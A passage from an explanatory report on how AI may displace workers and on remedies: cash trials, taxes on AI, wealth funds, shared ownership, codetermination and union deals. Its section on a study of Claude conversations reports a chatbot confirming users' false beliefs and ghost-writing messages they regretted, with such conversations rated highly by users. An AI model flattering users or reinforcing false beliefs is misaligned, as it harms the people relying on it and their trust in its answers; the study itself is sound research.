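where X is the amount of code arriving from AI and H is human effort. With both set at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and an infinite amount of code raises it only to 1.26. The equal weights are invented, but any weights would give a limit of this kind as long as the stage needs people.

Even the extra releases may not be worth much. Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four online stores, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of apps in the first three months after their release hasn't risen in any of the four stores. The additional apps may be poor, or users may take time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where AI might be doing more good.

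A programmer who reviews an agent's code all day is a necessary appendage. She is fairly powerful because little gets released without her, even if the agent writes almost all the code. Counting lines of code would therefore overstate how far machines have replaced her. But she would lose most of her power if agents learned to review and release software reliably.

### Software that manages people

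Some workers already take orders from software. For the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. In the United States, 90% of firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. Many of the tools are simple, such as programs that record working hours. But more than a quarter of the managers said they couldn't easily follow the tools' logic, and a similar share said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.

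Employers can also use software to discipline workers. Lecher (2019), in The Verge's *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for ‘productivity’*, drew on documents from a legal dispute over a Baltimore warehouse. Amazon's system measured how fast each person worked and how long they paused. It could generate warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input, though Amazon said supervisors could override it. In about a year, the warehouse dismissed roughly 300 people for working too slowly.

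These workers are the closest modern equivalent of Marx's factory hands. Amazon needed their work, so it pushed them to pack faster and had to replace those it dismissed, and it would be unable to ship parcels if they all walked out.

This kind of control doesn't seem to make people work better. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) combined results from 94 groups of workers, about 23,000 people. Monitoring was associated with slightly more stress and no improvement in performance. Workers can therefore lose agency without their employer getting better performance.

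The person who reviews the software's decisions may be less necessary than the people it manages. In a 2023 case about drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud, Uber argued that its employees had taken part in the decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that their part was little more than symbolic. Those employees are the nearest real example of the man who approves decisions on a screen. Uber's lawyers needed them to show that a human was involved, but the decisions would apparently have been much the same without them. This is one case about one kind of decision, so it doesn't show how common such jobs are.

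### What people hand over to chatbots

Some people follow a chatbot's advice about their private lives very closely, though nobody makes them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions go against her values. This is a narrower idea of disempowerment than losing influence over the economy or the state.

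In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might falsely convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into judging that economic needs matter more than nature, against her own values. Or it might write a public comment that misstates her position, and she might send it because she is short of time. Asking for advice wouldn't in itself disempower her, nor would losing a skill she doesn't need to understand the world or act on her values, such as navigating by the stars.

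Sharma and colleagues had AI models rate the conversations and checked a sample of the ratings against human ratings. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In such a conversation, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government was following him. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations.

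The risk was much higher on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, sent its words almost unchanged and came back for the next message.

Signs of actual harm were less common. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, the user had done something that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it because "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not come back to mention it. The share of people who ever have such a conversation must also be larger, since these figures are per conversation.

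Users rated these risky conversations higher than average. AI companies use ratings like these in training, so they could make the problem worse by giving people what they like. Among rated conversations, the share with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the people giving ratings may also have changed.

A man who sends a chatbot's love letters word for word isn't an unnecessary appendage in the economic sense. He contributes little to the letters, but he can stop whenever he likes, and they would have no purpose without him. The study is better evidence that people will give up decisions even when no employer or competitor is pressing them to. At present this is rare and mostly concerns private life. Sharma and colleagues worry about what would happen if people worked this way in important jobs and outcompeted those who still used their own judgement.

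### When experts expect AI to do the rest

Much of this evidence will look different if AI becomes better than almost everyone at office work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when AI scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) expect that to happen. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

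The panel considered a commercially available AI system that would outperform nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it could cost up to five times as much as employing a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen before 2039 and a 25% chance that it would happen after 2065. Without that assumption, their forecasts imply very roughly a one-in-five chance by 2039 and a two-in-five chance by 2050.

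These dates may be too late. When the panel answered, the record on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%, and by November it was ten times as high. The experts' median prediction was that, by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR found that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos could manage tasks of just over three hours. On the other hand, the definition covers every non-physical occupation, so one occupation that was hard to automate would be enough to push the dates back.

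A system that met the definition wouldn't immediately make office workers unnecessary either, because few employers would pay five times a person's wage for somewhat better work. But if the cost of running such a system fell by three quarters each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for a fixed task, it would match a person's wage in about 14 months.

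## Sharing the income and ownership of AI

If employers stopped needing most people, those people would need another source of income. A government could tax the owners of AI and send everyone money. It could also give people property that earns money, such as shares in AI companies, or put the companies under public control. The table shows what each arrangement would replace and who could end it.

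| Arrangement | What it replaces | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Regular cash payments | Income | Any government that can pass a budget |
| Public wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund whose returns belong to the public) | Income, from property that the state holds | Politicians who spend the fund or keep its returns |
| Personal shares | Property | Rulers or courts that stop protecting them; people can also sell them |
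| Cooperative or public AI companies | Property and some control | Members or politicians, or managers who stop answering to them |

### Cash payments

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Altman has often said that AI may make some form of it necessary, and this belief drove a large American trial, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

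*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a cash-payment trial in Texas and Illinois. Two non-profit organisations paid $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people on low incomes, chosen at random from 3,000 participants aged 21 to 40. The other 2,000 got $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%.

People who got $1,000 a month earned about $1,800 a year less, not counting the payments, than people who didn't. They worked one to two hours less a week, and the share of them in the labour market was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. The recipients mostly used the extra time for leisure, and they didn't find better jobs. They were happier than the comparison group in the first year, but the difference disappeared in the second.

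For every dollar a household received, it earned about 28 cents less, so it was still much better off. The lost work hurts today's economy, but it wouldn't matter if AI could do the same work more cheaply. The rise in happiness was brief, which is more worrying for a world without jobs because it suggests people get used to extra money fairly quickly.

*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger trial in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly paid about 23,000 adults. Payments were assigned at random among 295 villages.

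| Number of villages | Payment to each adult |
|---|---|
| 44 | $0.75 a day for 12 years |
| 80 | $0.75 a day for two years |
| 71 | About $500, in two instalments |
| 100 | Nothing |

When the researchers returned after almost two years, people in the villages with 12-year payments worked about as much as people in the villages without payments, but they did less farm work for wages and spent more time on their own businesses. These villages had 25% more businesses outside farming. People there were also more satisfied with their lives and reported much less depression.

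By then, adults in all three paid groups had received about the same amount, but businesses seemed to grow less in the villages where people expected payments to stop after two years. Some of these differences could be due to chance. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people who expect ten more years of payments have more reason to save up for a business. If so, a secure payment does more good than an equal one that may soon end. The large single payments helped businesses at least as much as the 12-year payments but improved mental health less.

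Neither trial can show how people would live on cash in a world without jobs. About 58% of the American participants were employed, according to ACF, a US family welfare agency. Someone with $1,000 a month can turn down a bad job and wait for a better one, so cash can increase her bargaining power, but only if someone wants to hire her. The new shops in Kenya also had customers because no machine could serve the villagers more cheaply.

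Most American pilots are even further from a universal income. The list used in Corinth and Mayhew's (2026) review includes any programme that makes regular payments without conditions, even if the programme covers only a small group of poor people. The money in the Texas, Illinois and Kenya trials came through non-profits, so these trials didn't test whether taxpayers would keep paying. Giving each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or a tenth of national output.

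### Taxes when wages shrink

Governments now raise much of their money from wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive a limit on how much they could raise this way. Call the labour share *s*, and let *ε* measure how strongly people cut their work when taxes take more of their pay. The most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of national output, is

s / (1 + ε × s)

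If *ε* is 0.5 (an invented value), a tax on wages can raise at most 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, but only about 10% when the labour share is 10%. American governments collect about 25% of output from all taxes combined. A wage tax alone could not raise that much once the labour share fell below 29%.

An example with invented figures illustrates the effect on a government's budget. In it, AI raises output by half while wages fall by three-quarters, and the government taxes wages at 30% and owners' income at 10%.

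| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 150 |
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 135 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 4.5 |
| Tax on owners' income | 4 | 13.5 |
| Total revenue | 22 | 18 |

The economy is richer, but the government has less money and far more people to support. Korinek and Lockwood would make up the shortfall mainly by taxing what people buy. Owners who live off their wealth would then pay tax whenever they spent it.

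Suppose that workers spend all their money after tax, and that consumer goods make up two-thirds of output. Before AI, workers could buy goods worth 42. The government would need a sales tax of about 61% to let workers buy the same amount after AI while it still spent 22 on public services. It would pay workers about 57, some of which they would pay back through higher prices. Owners could still buy more than twice as much as they did before AI. So the economy could easily support everyone, but the tax would be more than double Hungary's 27% value-added tax, the highest in the European Union.

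*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), by the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that such worries are overstated because the tax base would erode only if the labour share fell dramatically for many years, and displaced workers are unlikely to leave the labour market for good. This fairly describes past automation, and no country has yet seen a fall as large as the one in the example. But the paper assumes that AI will leave other jobs for people to move into. Displaced workers who find new jobs could also pay much less tax if those jobs pay less.

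Two common objections to taxing AI are that companies would move abroad and that growth would slow. Both apply more to some taxes than to others. A company can move its headquarters or data centres to a country with low taxes, but a sales tax depends on where its customers are. A rich owner could still move abroad and spend her money there. Land can't move, so it is safer to tax.

A yearly tax on robots or computer chips can slow growth by making them less profitable to build. A sales tax with a constant rate doesn't discourage investment in this way, because an owner pays the same rate whether she spends her money now or invests it and spends it later. Korinek and Lockwood also favour taxing profits beyond what makes an investment worthwhile, such as those of a monopoly. These taxes needn't slow growth, but it is hard to tell a monopoly's profits from the reward for taking a large risk.

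Slower automation might also help for a while. Korinek and Lockwood cite work showing that a tax on robots can push companies towards inventions that make workers more productive. Such a tax stops helping once labour has lost most of its value.

A sales tax also fails if owners hardly spend anything. This could happen if a few people owned most of the AI industry, had everything they wanted and reinvested the rest, or if AI systems came to control the capital themselves. In either case, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing AI capital directly. They compare this capital to a growing tree, because harvesting more now leaves less to grow later. In their simplest model, the best tax takes about 4% of the capital a year, a common estimate of how much more people value consumption now than a year later.

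If the capital would otherwise grow by 20% a year, the 4% tax on a stock of 100 gives people about 5 in the first year, and their income grows by 15% a year. When Korinek and Lockwood assume that people care more about spreading consumption evenly over time, the best rate rises to about 11%. People then get about 13 in the first year, but their income grows by only 7% a year.

All of this assumes that people can still make AI companies or AI systems pay. A government whose police and army ran on AI might be unable to collect a tax from whoever controlled that AI.

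### Token taxes

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. AI companies often charge by the token. With a 10% token tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the customer's country, so countries without AI companies of their own would benefit too.

A company could cheat by reporting too few tokens, so Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to keep their own count. If that failed, the tax office could charge a standard amount for each kind of model, as Norway has done with oil companies. As a last resort, inspectors could examine the model itself. Irwin and colleagues accept that nobody has yet solved the technical problems with the first two methods.

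Irwin and colleagues would charge a token tax only to final customers, because taxing businesses' use of AI would discourage investment. But exempting businesses conflicts with one of their main reasons for the tax, which is to stop favouring machines over taxed human workers. A company that replaced 100 clerks with AI would pay no token tax, while someone who asked a chatbot for recipes would pay it through her subscription. Revenue would also fall as tokens got cheaper, unless people bought many more of them.

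Companies could avoid the tax by running freely available models on their own computers. Irwin and colleagues suggest tracking this through a register of advanced chips. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do when European countries taxed digital services. A group of countries such as the European Union could resist this pressure better than a single country.

### Public wealth funds

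A state that owns part of the AI industry doesn't have to tax that part. In the example above, owners' income rises from 40 to 135. A public fund that owned a third of all capital would receive 45 of the 135, as much as workers lost in wages. Korinek and Lockwood describe such a fund as insurance, because it earns little extra if AI disappoints and a great deal if AI takes over most work. But the state has to buy the shares before they become expensive.

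Norway has the largest fund of this kind. The state puts its oil income into the fund, which invests only abroad and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. It is worth around $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend only the expected return, about 3% of the fund's value a year, and the money goes to public services and other parts of its budget rather than directly to citizens. Parliament could abandon this spending limit, but it has mostly kept to it since 2001.

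Alaska pays people directly. Its constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its oil royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, and since 1982 almost every resident, including children, has received a yearly dividend from the fund. The dividend reached $2,072 in 2015.

*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) examines whether the dividend made Alaskans work less. Because everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, Jones and Marinescu compared the state with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before 1982. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points.

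Jones and Marinescu think the dividend affected employment in two ways that roughly cancelled out. Some people worked less because they had more money, but they spent much of it locally, which created jobs for others. In an automated economy, their spending would mostly create work for machines. The dividend is also too small to live on, so it can't show what people would do if they had a full income without working.

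Alaska's politicians began cutting the dividend when low oil prices caused a state budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, leaving $1,022 per person. A state senator and two former senators sued, but Alaska's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature has to approve the dividend every year like any other spending. Michael Dunleavy was elected governor in 2018 after promising to restore the full amount, but the legislature wouldn't pay it. The dividend rose to $3,284 in 2022, when oil was expensive, but was only $1,000 in 2025.

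Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In a 2017 survey, 40% of Alaskans said the dividend had made quite a bit or a great deal of difference to their lives. Alaskans could vote throughout, but they couldn't protect the dividend from politicians who needed the money for other things. A full basic income would be harder to cut because people would depend on it for food and rent, but it would take up much more of the budget.

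### Shares for everyone

Politicians would find it harder to take back shares that people own personally. Britain gave every child born between September 2002 and early January 2011 at least £50 in an investment account, and most got £250 or more. A new government ended the scheme to save money, but children who already had accounts kept them.

The United States now has a similar scheme. Under a 2025 law, children born from 2025 to 2028 can get $1,000 from the government in an account that tracks the stock market, and families have been able to add money since July 2026. Even if AI made the account grow by 20% a year, the government's $1,000 would become only about $27,000 after 18 years. Someone who wanted to live on $30,000 a year by spending 4% of her savings annually would need $750,000.

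A larger grant, sometimes called universal basic capital, could give everyone a meaningful share of AI companies. The main danger is that poor people would sell their shares early. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold them cheaply, and a small group of rich and well-connected Russians ended up with many of the most valuable companies. A ban on selling would prevent this, but people would then depend on the government not to change the rules.

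AI companies have made proposals too. In January 2026 Amodei called for more progressive taxes, perhaps aimed at AI companies in particular, and wrote that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in AI-driven growth, but it did not specify how much companies should contribute.

In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a windfall clause, in which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Companies might agree because the promise costs them nothing unless they become enormously rich. The money could also go to people in other countries, whom an American tax or wealth fund would probably leave out.

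Even a very large windfall might give each person only a little money. Suppose the world's output is $100 trillion a year and one company makes a profit of $2 trillion. If it gives away 1% of its profits between $100 billion and $1 trillion and 20% of anything above that (invented rates), it pays $209 billion, or about $26 for each of the world's eight billion people.

A company might also change its mind about how it shares its profits. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised everything above that to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap in October 2025, before any investor had reached it, and the non-profit got about 26% of the company's shares instead. The public may even do better this way, since the shares are valuable without extraordinary profits. But OpenAI was able to renegotiate its promise when it wanted to raise more money.

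### Cooperatives and public ownership

None of the arrangements so far gives people much control over AI companies. A cooperative could, because its members own it and usually have one vote each. The largest group of worker cooperatives, Mondragon in Spain's Basque Country, has about 70,000 workers. When its appliance maker Fagor went bankrupt in 2013, the group found jobs in its other companies for many of Fagor's worker-owners.

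If a worker cooperative bought machines that could do all its work, the members could vote to stop working and keep the profits. They would have no reason to admit new members, so young people would get nothing. A customer-owned cooperative avoids this problem, since anyone who uses the service can join. American electric cooperatives work this way and serve about 42 million people. But building the best AI models takes enormous sums, which a cooperative can't easily raise without giving outside investors some control.

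A government could raise the money more easily. Schneier and Sanders, in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, praise Apertus, a language model built by Swiss public institutions on publicly owned computers. They argue that not having to make a profit gives its developers a reason to serve the public. Apertus shows that a state can build a useful model, but it is far less capable than the best commercial ones and earns no income for Swiss citizens.

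Full public ownership would go much further, letting the government decide what AI is for and share out everything AI earned without having to tax private owners. But the government would then own the machines, pay people's incomes and command the police. A government with that much power would have little need of its citizens, a problem that oil has caused in some countries. If citizens lost control of the government, they would have no independent companies or wealthy individuals to turn to for help.

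Partial ownership is less dangerous, but it may give the public little control. In August 2025, for example, the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

### Whether people could keep what they own

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that owning capital would keep people in charge. He compares human owners of capital to the landowning aristocrats of Europe before the Industrial Revolution, who owned most of the capital and dominated politics. Industrialists overtook the aristocrats within a century or two, because factories and railways became more valuable than farmland.

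Spreading their investments might not have saved the aristocrats. Much of the growth came from new companies, and many industrialists started with one factory and used its profits to pay for the next, so they didn't need an aristocrat's money. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital in the same way. He also points out that managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and expects AI to widen this gap.

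If the original owners lose a tenth of their share of the economy each time it doubles in size (an invented rate), their share will fall to about 35% of its original size after ten doublings. But the economy will then be about 1,000 times as large, so they will be more than 350 times as rich. Millidge accepts that people might live extremely well while their share shrinks. His objection therefore weakens the hope that ownership will preserve people's power much more than the hope that it will give them an income.

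The lost share would go to AI systems only if they could own property, which the law doesn't currently allow. Otherwise it would go to other people, such as the founders of new companies. One reader replied to Millidge that the comparison with aristocrats also fails if AI systems reliably do what their owners want. The aristocrats would have done much better if the industrialists and their workers had all been trying to make them richer.

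AI could also help people who don't know how to invest. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that everyone will have about equally good AI advisers, so people with no business sense will earn about the same percentage return as bankers. But anyone who started with nothing would still have nothing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly expects only a small fraction of people to go on earning a large income from capital.

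Millidge's own remedy is to prevent AI systems from pursuing long-term goals independently of people. He thinks companies have little reason to build such systems, since obedient ones are more useful. Another reader disagreed, arguing that an employee who can work towards distant goals is worth more than one who can't. The reader's view seems more likely, because a company saves more on supervision the longer an AI system can work alone.

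Owners also need someone to protect their property. In 1906 the US government gave each of 2,229 members of the Osage Nation in Oklahoma an equal share of the income from the tribe's oil. Oil made them some of the richest people in the world, and the law restricted the sale of their shares. But in 1921 Congress required many of them to have guardians, usually local white men, assuming they couldn't manage their money. Some guardians stole from them, and other people murdered Osage owners to inherit their shares.

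The Osage asked the federal government for help, and its investigators caught some of the killers. In 1925 Congress barred most outsiders from inheriting the shares. The Osage had to rely for protection on the same government that had put guardians in charge of their money, and dozens of them may have been murdered before they got it.

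## Giving workers a say over machines

Cash and shares can support people after they lose their jobs. Other proposals aim to keep people in work and let them help decide how employers use machines.

Pope Leo XIV argues for both in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching) that he signed on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. That earlier encyclical, by Pope Leo XIII, defended factory workers' right to organise and to earn a living wage. In his *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas”*, Leo XIV (2026) compared AI with the industrial changes of Leo XIII's time and said that no one "can be reduced to productivity".

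In the encyclical, he argues that work gives people more than an income, so financial aid can't be the only answer when machines replace them. He wants automation to come with verifiable measures for employment, retraining and workers' participation.

Governments could enforce some of this. A law could make a company publish how many jobs it cut and created when it installed an AI system, or keep a set number of people for several years. It could make the company pay for retraining and report how many trainees found work, and require managers to consult workers, or get their agreement, before buying the system. Inspectors could check all of these things, but not whether managers took the workers' advice seriously, and no law can ensure that employers will need the skills people learn. Even simple reporting depends on honesty. Since 2025, for example, New York has relied on companies that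 announce mass layoffs to tick a box on a form if automation is a cause.

The idea that work is more than income is harder to write into law, and a job quota could even undermine it. A company whose AI needed no help could meet its quota by paying people to approve decisions on a screen. The law would then be keeping these people on as unnecessary appendages, who earn a wage but have little of the purpose that Leo values.

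Catholic Stand's *Magnifica Humanitas*, a critical essay on the encyclical, objects that Leo relies on ideas from 1891 and 1981, which assume that people normally work for pay. AI calls that assumption into question. People could still care for their parents or run a choir without an employer, but this work would give them no leverage over the owners of AI.

### Tools that make workers more valuable

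In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue for changing which machines companies build. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by extending what workers can do.

They illustrate this with two imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance, a job that takes special training and pays Americans a median of $79,000 a year. One tool guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair. The other suggests tests to a trained mechanic, handles her paperwork and gives her realistic cases to practise on. Both would help keep planes flying, but the first would make a mechanic's training less valuable and the second would make it more valuable.

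Some helpful tools already exist. A Chinese delivery app added a chatbot that turns speech into text and text into speech, so that couriers with impaired hearing could phone customers. Their customer reviews had been worse than other couriers', but the gap closed after the app added the chatbot.

The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro worker AI*, complains that the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues left him unsure what "pro-worker AI" means. Some of the paper's examples support his complaint. Acemoglu and colleagues praise an assistant that advises cleaners and checks their work by camera, but they guess that its technology differs little from that of the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss drivers. They think the difference lies in what the employer intends. A government would therefore have trouble writing a rule that subsidised one and not the other.

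They have a better explanation of why companies might automate too much. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm produces output worth 100 and pays its skilled workers 60, which is more than they could earn elsewhere. Using a machine would reduce output to 95, after subtracting the machine's cost, and wages to 40. The owners' income would rise from 40 to 55 even though the firm produced less.

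Acemoglu and colleagues suggest several ways for the US government to encourage AI that helps workers. Public insurance pays for 43% of the country's health spending, and governments provide 92% of the money for schools, so governments could buy tools that help nurses and teachers do more. Public money has changed hospital technology before. About 10% of hospitals had electronic health records when Congress introduced payments and penalties in 2009, and almost all had them within a decade. The government could also direct some of its roughly $3 billion annual AI research budget towards systems that work well with people.

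Governments can also use taxes to influence automation. Suppose a clerk costs 100 before tax and software that does the same work costs 110. If the government taxes hiring at 25% and software at 5% (invented rates), the firm pays 125 for the clerk or 115.5 for the software, so it buys the software even though it costs society more. If the tax rates were equal, the clerk would be cheaper and the firm would keep the clerk.

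They wouldn't save it for long if AI kept getting cheaper. If the software's cost fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for the compute behind a fixed AI task, the software would be cheaper than the clerk within a month and would cost 27.5 after a year. Even if the government stopped taxing the clerk altogether, it would then have to tax the software at more than 260% to protect her.

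An assistant can also help train its user's replacement. The imaginary mechanic's assistant learns from cases that experienced mechanics have handled, and a company could use the same records to build a system that works alone. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that firms increasingly train AI on their own employees' work, and they want the law to give workers more control over this use of their work.

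They reply to the larger objection by arguing that AGI is probably distant and that it is "foolish to treat the AGI future as certain". They add that an assistant can be useful even if it makes mistakes, whereas a system that works alone has to be nearly flawless. Their confidence looks less justified now, because they wrote this in February 2026, before AI's scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sharply. But even a delay could help, because workers whom employers need for another ten years can use that time to win rights that last longer.

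### Workers on company boards

German workers have some of these rights through codetermination, the legal right to elect members of their company's board or works council. A works council shares decisions about matters such as working hours, monitoring and dismissal procedures. The supervisory board appoints the company's top managers and often has to approve large investments. Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, explain how the rules depend on the number of employees:

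| Employees | Works council | Workers' share of board seats |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | No | None |
| 5 to 500 | If workers elect one | Usually none |
| 501 to 2,000 | If workers elect one | One third |
| More than 2,000 | If workers elect one | Half, but shareholders can break ties |

Until August 1994, stock corporations (companies that issue shares) generally had to give workers a third of the board seats, even if they had 500 or fewer employees. A reform ended this rule for new corporations but kept it for existing ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) compared corporations founded in the two years before the change with those founded in the two years after. The two groups were otherwise similar, so any differences probably came from the worker directors.

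Wages were between 0.4% and 2.3% higher in the older group, depending on the method, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The data rule out an effect much above 4%. By comparison, American union members typically earn 10% to 20% more than similar non-union workers. Worker directors didn't raise the labour share either.

Jäger and colleagues found no sign that codetermination reduced investment, although critics had predicted that owners would invest less if workers could claim part of the returns. Companies with worker directors had, if anything, more machinery and buildings per worker, which suggests that worker directors did little to hold back machines.

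Results from elsewhere are similar. In 1991, Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation, and wages and productivity rose slightly. A comparison of ten major reforms in European democracies found no clear effect on wage growth or the labour share, though national figures are too imprecise to rule out an effect.

Jäger and Schoefer think the effects are small partly because shareholders can nearly always outvote the workers. Stronger rights might do more. Germany gave workers half the board seats in large coal and steel companies in 1951, and an older study found that wages in those industries rose by 6%, but this evidence is weaker because the study compared industry averages. Works councils may matter more than boards for everyday uses of AI because they share decisions about monitoring, but their effect can't be isolated using the 1994 reform.

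### Hollywood's agreements on AI

American screenwriters won a say over AI in 2023, when their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), went on strike for 148 days. Under the resulting agreement, summarised on the union's *Know Your Rights* page, a studio can't treat AI as a writer or require a writer to use it. It must also tell a writer if any material it gives her came from AI. If a studio generates a screenplay with AI and hires someone to improve it, it must treat her as the first writer and can't pay her the lower fee for a rewrite.

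These terms make AI less useful for cutting a writer's fee, but they don't determine how many writers a studio hires. Separate staffing rules do that for some programmes. According to the WGA's summary of its 2026 agreement, more streaming series will have to employ two writers during production, in addition to the showrunner.

The 2026 agreement also requires studios to notify the union if they license scripts to train commercial AI systems. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the agreement doesn't guarantee payment. The WGA (2026) announced in April that just over 90% of those who voted had approved the agreement.

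The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, tried to make AI performers as expensive as human ones. It was expected to demand that studios pay an actor's normal fee into a fund whenever they used a "synthetic" performer, such as the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused to consider this "Tilly Tax". They agreed instead to use union actors "overwhelmingly" and to replace one with a synthetic performer only if doing so brings "significant additional value". Producers must also show that the synthetic performer is better than a digital replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid.

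If the two sides disagree, the union can ask an arbitrator for damages greater than the actor's fee, so a studio risks paying more for the synthetic performer than for a person. But the agreement doesn't define "significant additional value", and an arbitrator might have to decide whether making a film much more cheaply counts. Members approved the deal by 91% to 9%, on a turnout of about 19%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

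These contracts are stronger than a promise because the unions can enforce them, but they bind only the companies that sign them. A new company that made films entirely with AI would not need to sign one, and it would have no actors or writers who could strike.

### Limits on automated managers

Couriers and drivers who work through apps have found it harder to organise, so the European Union has tried to protect them by law. About 43 million people in the EU work through such platforms, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses their employment status and the software that manages them.

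If a platform controls how someone works, the law presumes she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on Germany's plans, notes that the law's final text leaves each country to define much of what counts as control. Workers also gain the right to know how automated systems affect them, to have a person review important decisions and to contest the results. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms may not use software to infer workers' emotions or predict whether they will join a union.

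Only four EU countries met the 2 December 2026 deadline to put these rules into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*). They are Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, in Hungarian). The European Commission can take the others to court. Until those countries adopt the rules, couriers there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, though some countries, such as Spain, already have similar rules of their own.

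Even where the directive is in force, how much it helps workers depends on whether reviewers have enough time and the power to reinstate them. A courier gains little if the person reviewing her case approves whatever the software decided, as Uber's staff apparently did in the Amsterdam case. The directive also doesn't oblige platforms to keep using people, so it wouldn't stop a taxi company from replacing its drivers with self-driving cars.

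### Rights that could outlast jobs

All these arrangements depend on employers needing workers, as did the strength of Marx's factory workers. An essay in The New Republic argues that AI may eliminate jobs before the people who hold them can organise. Steelworkers shared a workplace and an employer, but displaced programmers and paralegals are scattered, and companies have stopped hiring the young people who would have joined them. The essay concludes that workers need to own part of the machines.

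Some legal rights could also survive, depending on whether they belong to a job or to a person:

| Right | If employers no longer needed workers |
|---|---|
| To strike | Would remain, but a strike would stop nothing |
| To elect directors or a works council | Would disappear as companies fell below the required number of employees |
| To the terms of a union agreement | Would last until the agreement expired |
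| To human review of a platform's decisions | Would help only those still working through platforms |
| To human review under EU data protection law | Would remain for everyone |
| To payment for the use of one's past work or likeness | Would last as long as the law protected it and someone wanted to use it |

EU data protection law already gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to have software alone make decisions that seriously affect them. The right covers loan refusals as well as dismissals, so people don't need a job to use it.

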